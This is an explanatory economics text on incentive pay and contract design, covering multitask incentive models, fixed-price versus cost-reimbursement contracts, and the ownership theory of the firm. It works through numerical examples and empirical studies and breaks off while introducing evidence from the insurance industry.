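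## Why are people with several duties rarely paid by results?

A share of sales would give the shop's web manager a reason to work harder, but it would also make her income depend on luck. In the standard economic model of incentive pay, the employer weighs these two effects for a worker with a single task. Holmstrom and Milgrom extended the model to workers with several tasks and found that a flat wage can then be the best contract, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

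### The model with one task

Suppose an agent chooses an amount of effort t, which is worth t to the principal and costs the agent t²/2. The principal can't see t, only a measure x = t + ε, where ε is luck that averages zero and has variance σ². She pays a fixed sum β plus a rate α for each unit of x. The agent increases his effort until one more unit would cost as much as it earns him, so t = α.

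An agent who dislikes risk values an uncertain income at less than its average. In this model the difference is ½rα²σ², where r measures how much he dislikes risk. The two sides together gain α − α²/2 − ½rα²σ². The fixed sum β drops out because it only moves money between them. If r and σ² both equal 1, the gain is α − α², which is greatest at a rate of 0.5. Without luck, the best rate would be 1 and the gain would double from 0.25 to 0.5. If the principal set a rate of 1 despite the luck, the risk to the agent would reduce the gain to zero.

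More generally, the best rate is α = B′/(1 + rC″σ²), where B′ is the value of a little more effort and C″ is how quickly extra effort gets harder for the agent. The rate should be high if the measure is accurate (low σ²), the agent is not very averse to risk (low r), and he responds strongly to pay (low C″). By this formula, a publication would have good reason to pay its staff reporters by the word, because words are easy to count.

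In 1987, Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a straight-line pay formula is the best possible contract in a model where the agent adjusts his effort continuously as he watches his results accumulate. They thought the model best suited piece rates and commissions over periods of a month to perhaps a year.

### Adding a duty that nobody can measure

Americans were arguing over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to focus on the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication. Some teachers might also cheat. In 1989, a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her pupils answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating.

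Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled a teacher who divides her effort between tested skills, t₁, and higher-order thinking, t₂. The school sees only the test scores, x = t₁ + ε₁. The best rate of pay for test scores is their equation (7):

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are how much the school gains from a little more of each kind of teaching. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly extra effort on each kind becomes more costly to the teacher. C₁₂ is the cross-cost, how much extra effort on one kind raises the cost of extra effort on the other. As before, r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the amount of luck in the scores.

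For each extra unit of tested teaching, the teacher gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of untested teaching. The top line is therefore the value of the extra tested teaching minus the value of the untested teaching she gives up. The expression in round brackets is how quickly extra tested teaching gets harder for her once she has cut back on untested teaching. Cutting back makes it easier for her to respond to the bonus.

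If the two kinds of teaching don't compete, C₁₂ is zero and the equation reduces to the one-task formula. The table shows what happens as they compete more, with every other term set to 1. The last two columns show what the teacher would do if the school ignored the second duty and kept the rate at 0.50, assuming the cost terms stay constant and she starts out doing plenty of both.

| Cross-cost C₁₂ | Best rate for test scores | Change in tested teaching at a rate of 0.50 | Change in untested teaching at a rate of 0.50 |
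|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | +2.63 | −2.37 |
| 1 | 0 | Takes all her attention | Falls to nothing |

With a cross-cost of 0.9, the bonus changes the timetable a lot but adds only 0.26 units of teaching overall. With a cross-cost of 1, the teacher finds an hour of one kind of teaching exactly as tiring as an hour of the other. Any bonus for test scores would then make her drop the untested teaching completely, so the best bonus rate is zero.

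More accurate tests would not always justify a bonus. If the untested teaching is worth twice as much as the tested teaching and the cross-cost is 0.5, the best rate is zero even if the scores contain no luck. If the untested teaching were worth still more, the equation would give a negative rate, and the school would pay the teacher less for better scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an agent who can lower the measured result without effort would then do so, which leaves zero as the best practical rate.

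The argument reverses if the two kinds of teaching help each other. With a cross-cost of −0.5, the best rate rises to 0.86, because a teacher who works harder on the basics finds the rest easier too. Supporters and opponents of test-based pay could therefore agree on the model and still disagree about the sign of C₁₂. The formula depends on whether the duties compete for the teacher's effort, and not directly on whether pupils benefit more from having both skills together.

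In a survey of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) drew the general prediction that firms will not use explicit pay for performance in jobs where workers have many opportunities to shift effort between activities. This prediction covers only explicit incentives, so a salaried web manager may still work hard for a promotion or for a bonus that depends on her boss's opinion.

### When a flat fee is best

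Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 is about a contractor who remodels a home. They observed that commercial building contracts often reward or penalise the builder for when he finishes, but home remodelling contracts seldom do, even though delays are common and can be very disruptive. They attribute this to commercial work being more standardised, which lets commercial buyers specify and check its quality. A homeowner can measure lateness but can't easily prove that a contractor was careless, discourteous or unhelpful with advice.

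Suppose a contractor will happily work eight hours a day for a flat fee. If he spends six hours on careful work and two on keeping to the schedule, the day is worth £400 to the homeowner. Without any careful work, it is worth nothing. Now she adds a small bonus for progress against the schedule. An hour of careful work tires him as much as an hour spent on the schedule but no longer pays as well, so he spends all his time on the schedule and the job is worthless to her. A penalty for progress wouldn't help either, because he would ignore the schedule. She does best to pay the flat fee with no bonus or penalty, whatever the contractor's attitude to risk.

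This result holds only if the unmeasured duty is essential. If a kitchen with a rough finish were still worth £350 a day, a strong bonus for speed might be worth paying. The duties must also compete for the same attention. If they competed less closely, equation (7) could give a reduced but positive rate. Finally, the contractor must be willing to do some work without being paid more for doing more. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people may enjoy working up to some limit and need incentives only to go beyond it. Without that assumption, a contractor on a flat fee would do no work, like the agent in the first section who always took the free action.

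The model exaggerates how suddenly a real contractor would respond to a bonus. One who takes pride in his work, or wants the homeowner to recommend him, won't ruin a kitchen for a small bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention that deadline bonuses may be rare because homeowners often change the design halfway through, which cancels any agreed date. One could test the two explanations on home projects whose design rarely changes but whose quality is hard to check. If Holmstrom and Milgrom's main explanation is right, deadline bonuses should still be rare there.

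The flat fee also makes the contractor easier to direct. He earns the same however he divides his eight hours, so he has no reason to resist when the homeowner tells him how to divide them. If the shop's web manager earned a share of sales on top of her salary, she would lose money whenever the shop moved her from product pages to the warehouse system.

### Changing the job instead of the pay

An employer who wants stronger incentives can sometimes assign the measurable duties to one person and the rest to another. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for higher-order thinking, at different times of day. The first teacher would have no untested teaching to neglect. With the numbers in the table, the school could reward her for test scores at the one-task rate of 0.50, however closely the two duties would have competed in a combined job.

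Holmstrom and Milgrom studied this choice in a model where an employer divides many small tasks between two identical workers. They found that the employer should never make both workers' pay depend on the same task, because both would then bear the risk of bad luck in it. She should also give one worker the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the tasks that are easiest. The second worker should have stronger incentives and do more work. In the shop, one person might earn a fee for each routine delivery question they answer, while a colleague on a salary deals with complaints.

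The model leaves out any benefit from doing related tasks together. Someone who handles complaints may learn which product pages confuse people, and the shop would lose that knowledge if it split the job too finely. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that employers can't always separate tasks, since whoever sews a seam has to decide both how fast and how carefully to sew it. They also assume that luck affects each task independently. If the same website fault would spoil the results of two tasks, the shop has an extra reason to give the tasks to different people, because it can then compare their results.

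Employers can also restrict what else a worker does. Many offices banned personal phone calls. Holmstrom and Milgrom, who examined when such bans make sense, suggest that this was partly because a complete ban is easier to enforce than a rule limiting calls to 2 per cent of working time.

Suppose an hour of a salesman's time is worth £30 to the shop. He also has a private sideline, which is worth £40 an hour to him at first, but £10 an hour less for each hour he has already spent on it. If he earns a commission of £25 for each hour of selling, he will stop working on the sideline after an hour and a half, when it too is worth £25 an hour. He will gain £48.75 from it, and the shop will lose selling time worth £45. The shop should allow this, because it could reduce his fixed pay a little and leave both of them better off. But on a flat wage he would spend four hours on the sideline, stopping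 only when more time on it was worth nothing to him. He would gain £80 and the shop would lose £120, so the shop should ban it. With these figures, a ban is worthwhile whenever the commission is below £20 an hour.

Restrictions can therefore replace incentives when performance is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this result to explain why commission sellers often have more freedom during the day than office workers on fixed wages, and why bureaucracies have so many rigid rules. They predicted that firms would rely more on performance pay when people work from home, though in 1991 they had only casual observation to support this. In the model, a firm relaxes its rules and strengthens its incentives when performance becomes easier to measure. An employer may do better to ban a valuable sideline than a less valuable one if people are more tempted to spend too long on the valuable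 one.

They applied similar reasoning to the ownership of equipment to explain why contractors tend to have stronger incentives than employees.

### Measures that reward the wrong work

Besides missing some duties, a measure may respond to work that the principal doesn't want. Baker showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) that when an agent's pay depends on something other than the principal's real objective, the contract generally falls short of the ideal, even if the agent is indifferent to risk.

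Suppose the shop pays its web manager for each visit to the site. Visits and profits both rise before Christmas, so they move together in the shop's records. But she can attract visits by writing either better product descriptions or sensational headlines. Each unit of effort on either brings in one visit, but only effort on descriptions adds to profit, at £1 per unit. Each activity costs her half the square of the effort she puts into it. If the shop pays £α per visit, she puts α units of effort into each activity, and she and the shop together gain α − α². The best rate is again 0.5 and the gain is 0.25, as in the first example, although this example involves no luck. If the shop could pay for descriptions alone, the gain would be 0.5.

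The match between the two examples illustrates Holmstrom and Milgrom's point, made in a footnote, that when an agent can waste effort on manipulating the measure, the best incentives can be the same as if luck were the only problem. But the remedies differ. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) treats distortion and risk as separate properties of a performance measure. A more accurate count of visits would reduce the manager's risk but would still reward her for the headlines.

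Paying by results can also lead people to put in effort at the wrong times. In Baker's 1992 model, this can happen because the agent knows more about the circumstances than the principal does. A manager paid for visits will work hardest on days when visits are easy to attract, which may not be the days when the shop most needs her. Developers face a related problem when they train AI systems on a measurable reward.

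### Do workers neglect what their pay leaves out?

The clearest experimental support comes from *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015), a study of 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China. The workers did simple jobs such as packing alarms and fitting parts into clock modules. Their managers recorded how much each person produced, but inspected no more than 5 per cent of the goods and didn't trace defects to individuals. The researchers secretly hired inspectors to check every item and record who had made it.

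After a baseline period, half the workers in each session received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped conditions. The target was usually demanding, averaging 24 per cent above baseline output, and the bonus was roughly 40 per cent of normal pay.

Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised output by 16.2 per cent and the defect rate by an estimated 72.4 per cent. Defects remained rare, however. With the encouraging letter, workers made on average 1.2 per cent of the mistakes they could have made, and with the bonus they made 1.6 per cent. This difference narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. About a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, so the estimated percentage increase is sensitive to how one handles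 the zeros, but Hong and colleagues report that their result held up when they handled them differently.

Nearly all of the effect came from workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. The bonus raised their output by 29 per cent and was associated with a 97 per cent rise in their defect rate. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7 per cent more, with no statistically significant change in defects. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) reached the same conclusion about quality in the published version of the study. They suggest that the piece-rate workers were already close to their limits. But this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between the letters, because the researchers didn't decide who normally earned a flat wage, and the two groups did different jobs in different factories.

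The encouraging letter raised output by about 9 per cent over the baseline without a significant increase in defects. Evidently, some workers could and would produce more without extra pay, which fits the assumption in Proposition 1 that people on a flat wage will do some unrewarded work. The result also suggests that the additional defects came from the bonus and weren't an unavoidable result of working faster.

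The experiment supports the theory's prediction about workers better than its prediction about employers. Output rose so much that the bonus increased production even after subtracting the defective work, so the factories' managers might have been wise to pay it and tolerate the defects. The study didn't examine whether the firms would have profited from keeping the bonus. Hong and colleagues found very few studies of how competing duties affect the contracts that firms choose, so there is little evidence on the prediction about employers.

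Other experiments have often found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues think this is partly because workers in those studies knew that someone could see the unrewarded part of their work. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, managers could observe quality, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce it. When the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to submit reports on time, they became much faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter. An employer may therefore be able to protect an unrewarded duty by checking it.

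The evidence on teachers is also more encouraging than Holmstrom and Milgrom's example. Experiments in Kenya and India found that performance pay improved results on the rewarded measures without harming the unrewarded ones. These studies are good evidence that performance pay doesn't make teachers abandon everything outside the bonus formula, but they can't show how it affects curiosity or creative thinking unless they measured those too.

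Paying workers for one part of a job sometimes improves their work on the unrewarded part. *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) set out to explain why the evidence was mixed. In its experiments, people on a piece rate produced higher-quality work than people on a flat wage. The paper's explanation is that workers don't know how closely their employer can monitor them. When an employer offers a piece rate, they infer that it can check their work well, so they take more care over quality. This effect would presumably weaken once workers learned that nobody was checking. The workers in Fujian already knew how rarely their managers inspected the goods, which may be why they responded differently.

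## When can work be specified well enough to buy at a fixed price?

If a homeowner redesigns her kitchen halfway through a fixed-price job, she and the contractor have to agree on a new price, because the old one covered only the original design. She could avoid much of this bargaining with a cost-plus (or cost-reimbursement) contract, which pays the contractor's actual costs plus a fee, but he would then have little reason to keep his costs down.

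### Savings against changes

*Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) models the choice between fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts, starting from facts about private construction. Suppose the shop asks a studio to build a new warehouse system. At a fixed price, the studio keeps whatever it saves, so it looks for savings and finds £10,000. If the shop reimburses its costs, the studio has no reason to look. But each change of plan costs the two sides together £4,000 more under a fixed price than under reimbursement. The studio quotes a high price for the change because the shop can't easily hire someone else mid-job, and work slows down while they argue. Under reimbursement, the studio makes the change and bills for the hours.

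With two changes, the fixed price leaves the two sides £2,000 better off in total than reimbursement would, but with three it leaves them £2,000 worse off. Reimbursement is therefore better if they expect more than 2.5 changes (£10,000/£4,000). Studios competing for the job will price likely changes into their quotes, so the shop can't avoid the cost by insisting on a fixed price.

The shop can reduce the number of changes by paying for a more detailed design before work starts. Suppose each extra round of design costs £2,500 and halves the expected number of changes. The table shows the cost of design plus the loss from changes under a fixed price, for a simple job that would need 4 changes without extra design and a complex one that would need 16.

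| Extra rounds of design | Simple job: changes | Simple job: total cost | Complex job: changes | Complex job: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | £16,000 | 16 | £64,000 |
| 1 | 2 | £10,500 | 8 | £34,500 |
| 2 | 1 | £9,000 | 4 | £21,000 |
| 3 | 0.5 | £9,500 | 2 | £15,500 |
| 4 | 0.25 | £11,000 | 1 | £14,000 |
| 5 | 0.125 | £13,000 | 0.5 | £14,500 |

For the simple job, two rounds of design bring the total down to £9,000, which is less than the £10,000 the studio would save, so the shop should choose a fixed price. For the complex job, the total never falls below £14,000, so the shop should reimburse the studio's costs instead. Changes then no longer cause the extra loss, so in this example the shop has no reason to buy extra design. The simple job therefore starts with nearly complete plans and the complex one with a sketch. Bajari and Tadelis likewise conclude that buyers should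 prefer cost-plus contracts for more complex projects.

A job is complex in this sense if its plans may have to change in many ways, whatever its size. Five hundred near-identical product pages are a big job but easy to describe, while a small program that links the tills to the accounts may run into many unforeseen problems. The £10,000 is a real saving only if the studio doesn't achieve it through careless work that the shop can't detect, which is the multitask problem again.

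The shop could compromise by paying half of any cost overrun. Bajari and Tadelis discuss why buyers might prefer a pure fixed-price or cost-plus contract to other incentive contracts. One plausible reason is that a studio bearing half the cost of a change still has to bargain over how much to raise the agreed price. The compromise would weaken the studio's incentive to save money while leaving most of the disputes over price changes in place.

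Reimbursing a studio's hours is close to paying a wage, because the shop can redirect the work without agreeing on a new price. A 1999 version of the model also considered production inside the firm, which did better than buying from outside when the product was more complex.

### What changes cost on a building site

A buyer of pencils or photocopiers can describe the item and take the lowest bid. Paving a road is harder to describe, because nobody knows exactly what lies under the old surface. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2007) used 414 paving contracts from 1999 and 2000 to estimate what such surprises cost California's transport department, Caltrans.

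The department's engineers list every item of work and estimate the quantity of each. Contractors bid a price per unit for each item, and the job normally goes to the contractor with the lowest total at the estimated quantities. The contract therefore fixes the price of a ton of asphalt but not the number of tons. Small differences in quantity need no negotiation, but the parties can reopen the price of an item if its quantity is at least 25 per cent off the estimate. They have to negotiate if the work itself changes, for example because the ground turns out to be unstable and the contractor must dig it out.

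Contractors can exploit a poor estimate under this system. Suppose the engineers list 25,000 tons of asphalt and 10,000 square yards of pavement, but a contractor expects the job to need 30,000 tons and 7,000 square yards. If he raises his asphalt price from $25 to $26.60 a ton and cuts his pavement price from $9 to $5 a square yard, his total bid stays the same but he will collect $20,000 more. In practice, contractors did little of this. When an item's quantity exceeded the estimate by 10 per cent, they had priced it only about a quarter of 1 per cent higher, perhaps because Caltrans can reject lopsided bids.

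The changes themselves were much more expensive. The average winning bid was $3.2 million, and Caltrans paid an average of $155,092 more than the bid. Bajari and colleagues wanted to estimate adaptation costs, which are the costs of changes beyond the extra labour and materials, including haggling, lawsuits and disruption to the work. Nobody records these costs, so the researchers inferred them from the bids.

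A contractor who expects to profit from changes should lower its bid by a dollar for each dollar of expected profit to win the job. For certain kinds of change, contractors instead bid about two dollars higher for each extra dollar Caltrans later paid, so the changes must have cost them more than they brought in. Adaptation costs were estimated at about 10 per cent of the winning bid in the 2007 version of the study and at 7.5 to 14 per cent in the published version (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014).

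On an average-sized contract, 10 per cent would be $320,000, about twice the average overrun. An agency that judged its contracts only by overruns would miss much of the cost of poor planning, because contractors had already included it in their bids.

Contractors might also have bid high on jobs that were difficult in ways the data didn't capture, and such jobs may need more changes. Bajari and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for the engineers' cost estimates and the distance each contractor had to travel, among other things. They also compared jobs under different Caltrans engineers, who have some discretion over extra payments. The study's estimates remained large. But the model assumes that contractors foresee the changes correctly, and the 10 per cent includes disruption that would occur under any contract. The study is good evidence that changes are expensive, but because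 all the jobs used the same unit-price system, it is only indirect evidence that cost reimbursement would have been cheaper.

In an extreme case, Boston's "Big Dig" road project, the builders and their clients made 12,000 changes to more than 150 contracts, which led to $1.6 billion in cost overruns, or about $133,000 per change. The *Boston Globe* traced about $1.1 billion of this to deficient designs, mostly incomplete ones, though who was responsible remained fiercely disputed.

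Governments in developed countries rely mostly on competitive tendering, partly because an international agreement requires it for large orders. Private buyers are free to choose how they find a builder, and Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis found that they negotiated almost half of their non-residential building projects in Northern California between 1995 and 2000. An auction requires a plan that every bidder can price, whereas a buyer who negotiates can work out the plan with the builder. The figure fits the theory, but it covers only how buyers chose their builders, and those who negotiated may still have agreed on a fixed price.

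### When should a firm stop buying and start making?

Oliver Williamson treated adapting to change as the main purpose of economic organisation. Markets adapt well when people can respond separately. If the price of fuel rises, car makers start designing vehicles that use less of it without being told to. When several people must adjust together, a manager who can give instructions has the advantage.

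*Transaction Cost Economics* (Tadelis and Williamson, 2012) describes how Boeing outsourced production of its 787 airliner on a scale it had never tried before. By late 2007, its suppliers were so busy with their own problems that they neglected how the parts would work together, and the aircraft fell seriously behind schedule. Boeing eased the problem by buying the fuselage supplier in 2009. We can't tell from this one case how Boeing would have done if it had made the fuselage itself from the beginning.

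Williamson looked for features of a transaction that would predict which arrangement suits it. One is uncertainty, because it determines how often the parties will have to change their plans. Another is asset specificity, his term for how much of an investment's value would be lost if the parties stopped dealing with each other. A shop's delivery van keeps most of its value if the shop closes, but software written around the layout of its warehouse doesn't.

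Specificity can also develop without anyone planning it, as people learn about each other's business. Ten studios may compete to build the warehouse system, but a year later only the winner understands how it works. Williamson called this change from many possible suppliers to one the "Fundamental Transformation". If the shop then needs something the contract doesn't cover, the studio can refuse to do more than the contract requires unless the shop pays a high price, which economists call hold-up.

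In the earlier example, uncertainty raises the number of changes and specificity raises the loss from each one. If specificity doubled the loss to £8,000, the break-even point would fall from 2.5 changes to 1.25. The total loss is the number of changes multiplied by the loss from each, so neither feature does much harm alone. Frequent changes cost little if the shop can always find another studio at the going rate, and dependence on one studio is harmless if the contract never needs changing. Tadelis and Williamson likewise argue that a complete long-term contract could, in principle, deal with specificity.

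Williamson (2009) summed up the prediction in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*. Simple market contracts usually work well for investments that are useful to many buyers, but the advantage shifts towards doing the work inside the firm as the two sides come to depend on each other and face larger disturbances. Long-term contracts suit the cases in between. The shop might buy standard cardboard boxes from the cheapest seller, sign a three-year maintenance agreement with the studio that built its warehouse system, and hire a developer if the system needs changing every week. It could also accept a more standard system that suits it less well but that other studios understand.

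Williamson originally listed frequency alongside these two features, because a firm can justify the fixed cost of doing something itself only if it does it often. Wernerfelt's landlord likewise employs a superintendent only if the building has a steady flow of repairs. But frequent dealings also give an outside studio a reason to behave well, since it wants the next project. Tadelis and Williamson therefore call the effect of frequency ambiguous and leave it out of their main account.

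Williamson also answered the complaint that Coase's theory was hard to test. He insisted that a cost matters only if it differs between the arrangements being compared, and that the theory must make predictions that evidence could contradict.

### Does repeat business favour a fixed price?

Repeated dealing can favour either contract. If the studio wants more work from the shop, it may stop overcharging for changes. If the loss per change fell from £4,000 to £1,000, a fixed price would be better for up to ten changes. But the studio may also take more care with the shop's money when the shop is reimbursing its costs. If a fixed price then saved only £4,000 instead of £10,000, reimbursement would be better after a single change.

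Evidence from offshore drilling suggests that the effect on incentives is larger, at least there. In *The Effect of Repeated Interaction on Contract Choice*, Corts and Singh (2004) found that oil and gas companies were less likely to choose a fixed-price contract the more often they dealt with a driller. In the Gulf of Mexico, these companies mostly pay for a rig by the day. The oil company designs the well and writes the drilling procedures, since it usually knows more about the geology, and it pays for the extra days if the work goes slowly. A driller who hopes to be hired again has a reason not to waste time. The pattern could have other causes. For instance, companies may save their most unpredictable wells for drillers they know, and those wells would suit a day rate with any driller.

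Reputation with other customers can have a similar effect. When a software project runs late, it is often hard to tell whether the programmers were slow or the client kept changing its mind. In *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, Banerjee and Duflo (2000) studied 230 projects by 125 Indian firms that wrote customised software. Both the original contracts and the outcome after renegotiation varied with firm characteristics plausibly linked to reputation. The original contracts evidently left some matters open, and a firm's reputation seems to have influenced how the parties settled them. Firms with good reputations may also attract different clients and projects, so the effect of reputation is hard to isolate.

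In the lecture slides *Firms/Contracts Lecture 1*, the economist Olken infers from models of reputation that contracts will change as a relationship develops, because sellers may have to take a loss at first to establish it. A new studio might offer the shop a fixed price for its first project and absorb the overruns, then bill by the hour once the shop trusts it. If so, work that is hard to specify may sometimes be sold at a fixed price because the buyer doesn't yet know the supplier.

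### Buying a project in stages

A buyer who can't describe a whole project may still be able to describe the first part of it. The shop could pay a studio a fixed price to study how its staff pick and pack orders and to produce a plan. It could then agree a price for a trial system in one aisle, and commission the rest after seeing how the trial goes. Each stage has its own task contract, although nobody could have written all three at the start.

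Suppose the shop buys the whole project at once and it needs six changes. A fixed price would save £10,000 but lose £24,000 on the changes, so reimbursement would be £14,000 better. Now suppose the shop divides the project into three stages, and the need for five of the six changes becomes clear before it has agreed a price for the stage they affect. Those five cause no extra loss, because there is no price to reopen. The sixth change costs £4,000 and the two additional agreements cost £1,500 each. The fixed prices still save £10,000, so they are now £3,000 better than reimbursement. Dividing the project also lets the shop abandon it if the trial goes badly.

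Dividing the project further would eventually waste money. With ten stages, the nine additional agreements would cost £13,500, more than the £10,000 saving, even if no surprise interrupted a stage. The saving might also shrink, because a studio that can count on only one stage has less reason to write code that will make later stages cheaper.

Some projects are hard to divide into stages. If the trial in one aisle shows that the shop should have organised its stock records differently, the studio will have to redo work the shop has already accepted and paid for. Stages work best when a surprise in one part seldom affects the others. A trial aisle probably meets this condition better than half a database. Boeing's suppliers each had a defined piece of the aircraft to build, and the trouble came from fitting the pieces together.

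Staging also leaves the open-ended part of the work with the buyer. Somebody at the shop has to judge what the trial showed, decide what to commission next and describe it well enough for a studio to price. That person has ongoing duties, even if everyone she deals with has a task contract. If nobody at the shop can do this, the shop would have to pay for advice from the same studio that sells it the work.

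Competition is also likely to weaken after the first stage. Any of ten studios could have written the plan, but the one that builds the trial system will know things about it that the other nine don't. To switch studios for the final stage, the shop would have to pay a new one to learn the system, so the current studio can raise its price by nearly that much before the shop would leave. The shop would be in a stronger position if the first contract had given it ownership of the code and required the studio to document it.

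## Who decides what a contract leaves out?

If the first contract gives the shop ownership of the code, the shop can take the later stages to another studio. But the studio then has less reason to put thought into code it can lose so easily. Economists have built a theory of the firm on this trade-off, in which ownership gives the owner more reason to invest and the other side less.

### Spending money before agreeing on a price

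Suppose the studio could spend £60,000 learning how the shop's staff work and fitting its software to them, which would make the system worth £100,000 more. Both sides can tell afterwards whether the studio did this well, but neither could prove it to a judge. So they can't write it into the contract, and have to agree on a price after the studio has spent the money.

If the improvement is useless unless the two sides reach a deal, and they split its value equally, the studio gets £50,000. It can't argue for more on the grounds that it spent £60,000, because that money is gone whether or not they agree. The studio foresees a loss of £10,000 and doesn't invest, so the two sides together miss a gain of £40,000. Missed gains like this are the main cost of hold-up in these models, and they can occur even when nobody cheats or breaks a promise.

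Now suppose the studio owns the code and could sell the improved version to another retailer for £60,000. A deal with the shop is worth £40,000 more than that, and the two sides split the extra £40,000 equally. The studio therefore gets £80,000 (£60,000 plus £20,000) and makes the investment, even though it never sells to the other retailer.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrated the problem with a printing press. The owner of the press charges a publisher $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 towards the cost of the press. Once he has installed it, the next-best customer at that site would pay only $3,500. The publisher can therefore push the price down by almost $2,000 before the owner would switch to that customer. The owner can also exploit a publisher who has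 no other press nearby, for example by inventing breakdowns or high maintenance bills.

Fear of hold-up also wastes money. The publisher may pay for a standby press it would not otherwise need, and both sides may avoid specialised equipment. Klein and his co-authors expected one firm to own both businesses when the risk of hold-up was serious. They pointed out that newspaper publishers, who needed a press immediately, generally owned one, while book publishers, who could plan ahead and use a printer anywhere in the United States, generally didn't.

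### What an owner can decide

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Grossman and Hart argued that this explanation was incomplete. It didn't explain why a printer who cheats his customers would stop once a customer had bought his business and made him an employee. And if mergers always reduced cheating, a firm could buy every supplier, keep the old owners on as managers and let them take their profits, so nothing would limit the size of firms.

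Their solution was to define ownership as the purchase of residual control rights, the rights to decide how an asset is used when the contract doesn't specify. For example, suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book, then finds it could sell more. If the contract doesn't cover another print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print more. The owner chooses among uses of the press much as the employer in Simon's model chooses among tasks for a worker.

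The parties could put some of these rights in the contract. Grossman and Hart imagined a power station next to a coal mine, with a boiler that works badly if the coal is impure. Nobody can list every possible impurity beforehand, but once the trouble turns out to be ash, the remedy is easy to describe. If the power station owns the mine, it can order the miners to dig where there is less ash, whereas if the mine owns the power station, it can have the boiler modified. A contract could let the power station choose where to dig, but dozens of other decisions may matter in other circumstances, so it may be cheaper to buy the mine and get the right to make all of them.

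In the model, the two sides always settle on the best decision once they know the facts. If a second print run is worthwhile, it will happen whoever owns the press, but a printer who owns it will get a better price. Ownership matters because it affects how much each side expects to be paid, and so how much each invests beforehand.

To see why ownership has a drawback, suppose the shop can also spend £110,000 retraining its staff and reorganising its stock records around the new system, which would add £200,000 of value. Without a deal, whoever owns the code can get 60 per cent of the value of their own investment, while the other side gets nothing from theirs.

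| Owner of the code | Studio's return if it invests £60,000 | Shop's return if it invests £110,000 | Who invests | Combined gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studio | £80,000 | £100,000 | Studio | £40,000 |
| Shop | £50,000 | £160,000 | Shop | £90,000 |
| Both, each with a veto | £50,000 | £100,000 | Neither | £0 |

The shop should own the code because its investment matters more. But this still discourages the studio from investing, so the two sides gain less than the £130,000 they could if both invested. Shared ownership is the worst option here because each side needs the other's permission to use the code. Grossman and Hart found that when two firms own separate assets and both have important investments to make, it may be better for them to stay separate, so that each has a moderate reason to invest. They also found that an owner may invest too much to strengthen its bargaining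 position.

The theory concerns only investments that the parties can't contract for. If a court could verify the studio's work on the software, the shop could pay for it, and it wouldn't matter who owned the code.

Grossman and Hart's definition also separates ownership from the method of payment. They give the example of shoemaking, much of which moved from workers' homes to factories. Even if the workers earned piece rates in both places, they would call the factory more integrated, because the manufacturer owned more of the machines. They made no distinction between an employee and a contractor if the firm provides all the equipment. The IRS, by contrast, treats who paid for the tools as only one clue to whether a worker is an employee.

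### From owning things to directing people

In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) extended the theory to people who own nothing. They treated ownership simply as the right to keep others from using an asset. If the shop owns the studio, it can dismiss a designer whose work it dislikes and keep her colleagues, the computers and the code, whereas as an outside customer it could only stop dealing with the whole studio.

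This gives another answer to Alchian and Demsetz, who compared dismissing an employee with changing grocers. A grocer who loses a customer still has his shop, but a dismissed employee loses access to the equipment that made her skills valuable. She therefore has a reason to learn skills useful to whoever controls that equipment.

Hart and Moore illustrated this with a chef on a luxury yacht. At a cost of 100, the chef can learn to cook a cuisine that is worth 240 to one customer, a tycoon, and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper's and the tycoon's agreement to earn anything from the skill. If the three split the 240 equally, the chef gets 80, which is less than the cost of learning, so he doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is easy to replace, so only the chef and the tycoon split the 240. The chef then gets 120, so he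 learns.

The chef would also learn if he owned the yacht. But suppose the skipper could add another 240 by learning the history of the local islands, at a cost of 100. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would have to share the 240 with both the chef and the tycoon, and his 80 wouldn't cover the cost. The chef and the skipper will both invest only if the tycoon owns the yacht, so the tycoon should own it even though he invests nothing. Nobody can earn anything from these skills without him, so making him the owner doesn't add another person to the negotiation.

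For the same reason, one person should own things that are useless without each other. If the chef owned the galley and the skipper owned the hull, either could stop the yacht from sailing. But owning equipment gives little power over people whose work doesn't depend on it. In Grossman and Hart's example, a client buys a law practice with only one lawyer and finds him no more willing to provide a special service than before.

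### Who owns the client list?

Grossman and Hart tested their theory against the American insurance industry. Some insurers own the list of policyholders that an agent has built up, so an agent who leaves can't take his clients with him. Independent agents own their lists and can move clients to another insurer.

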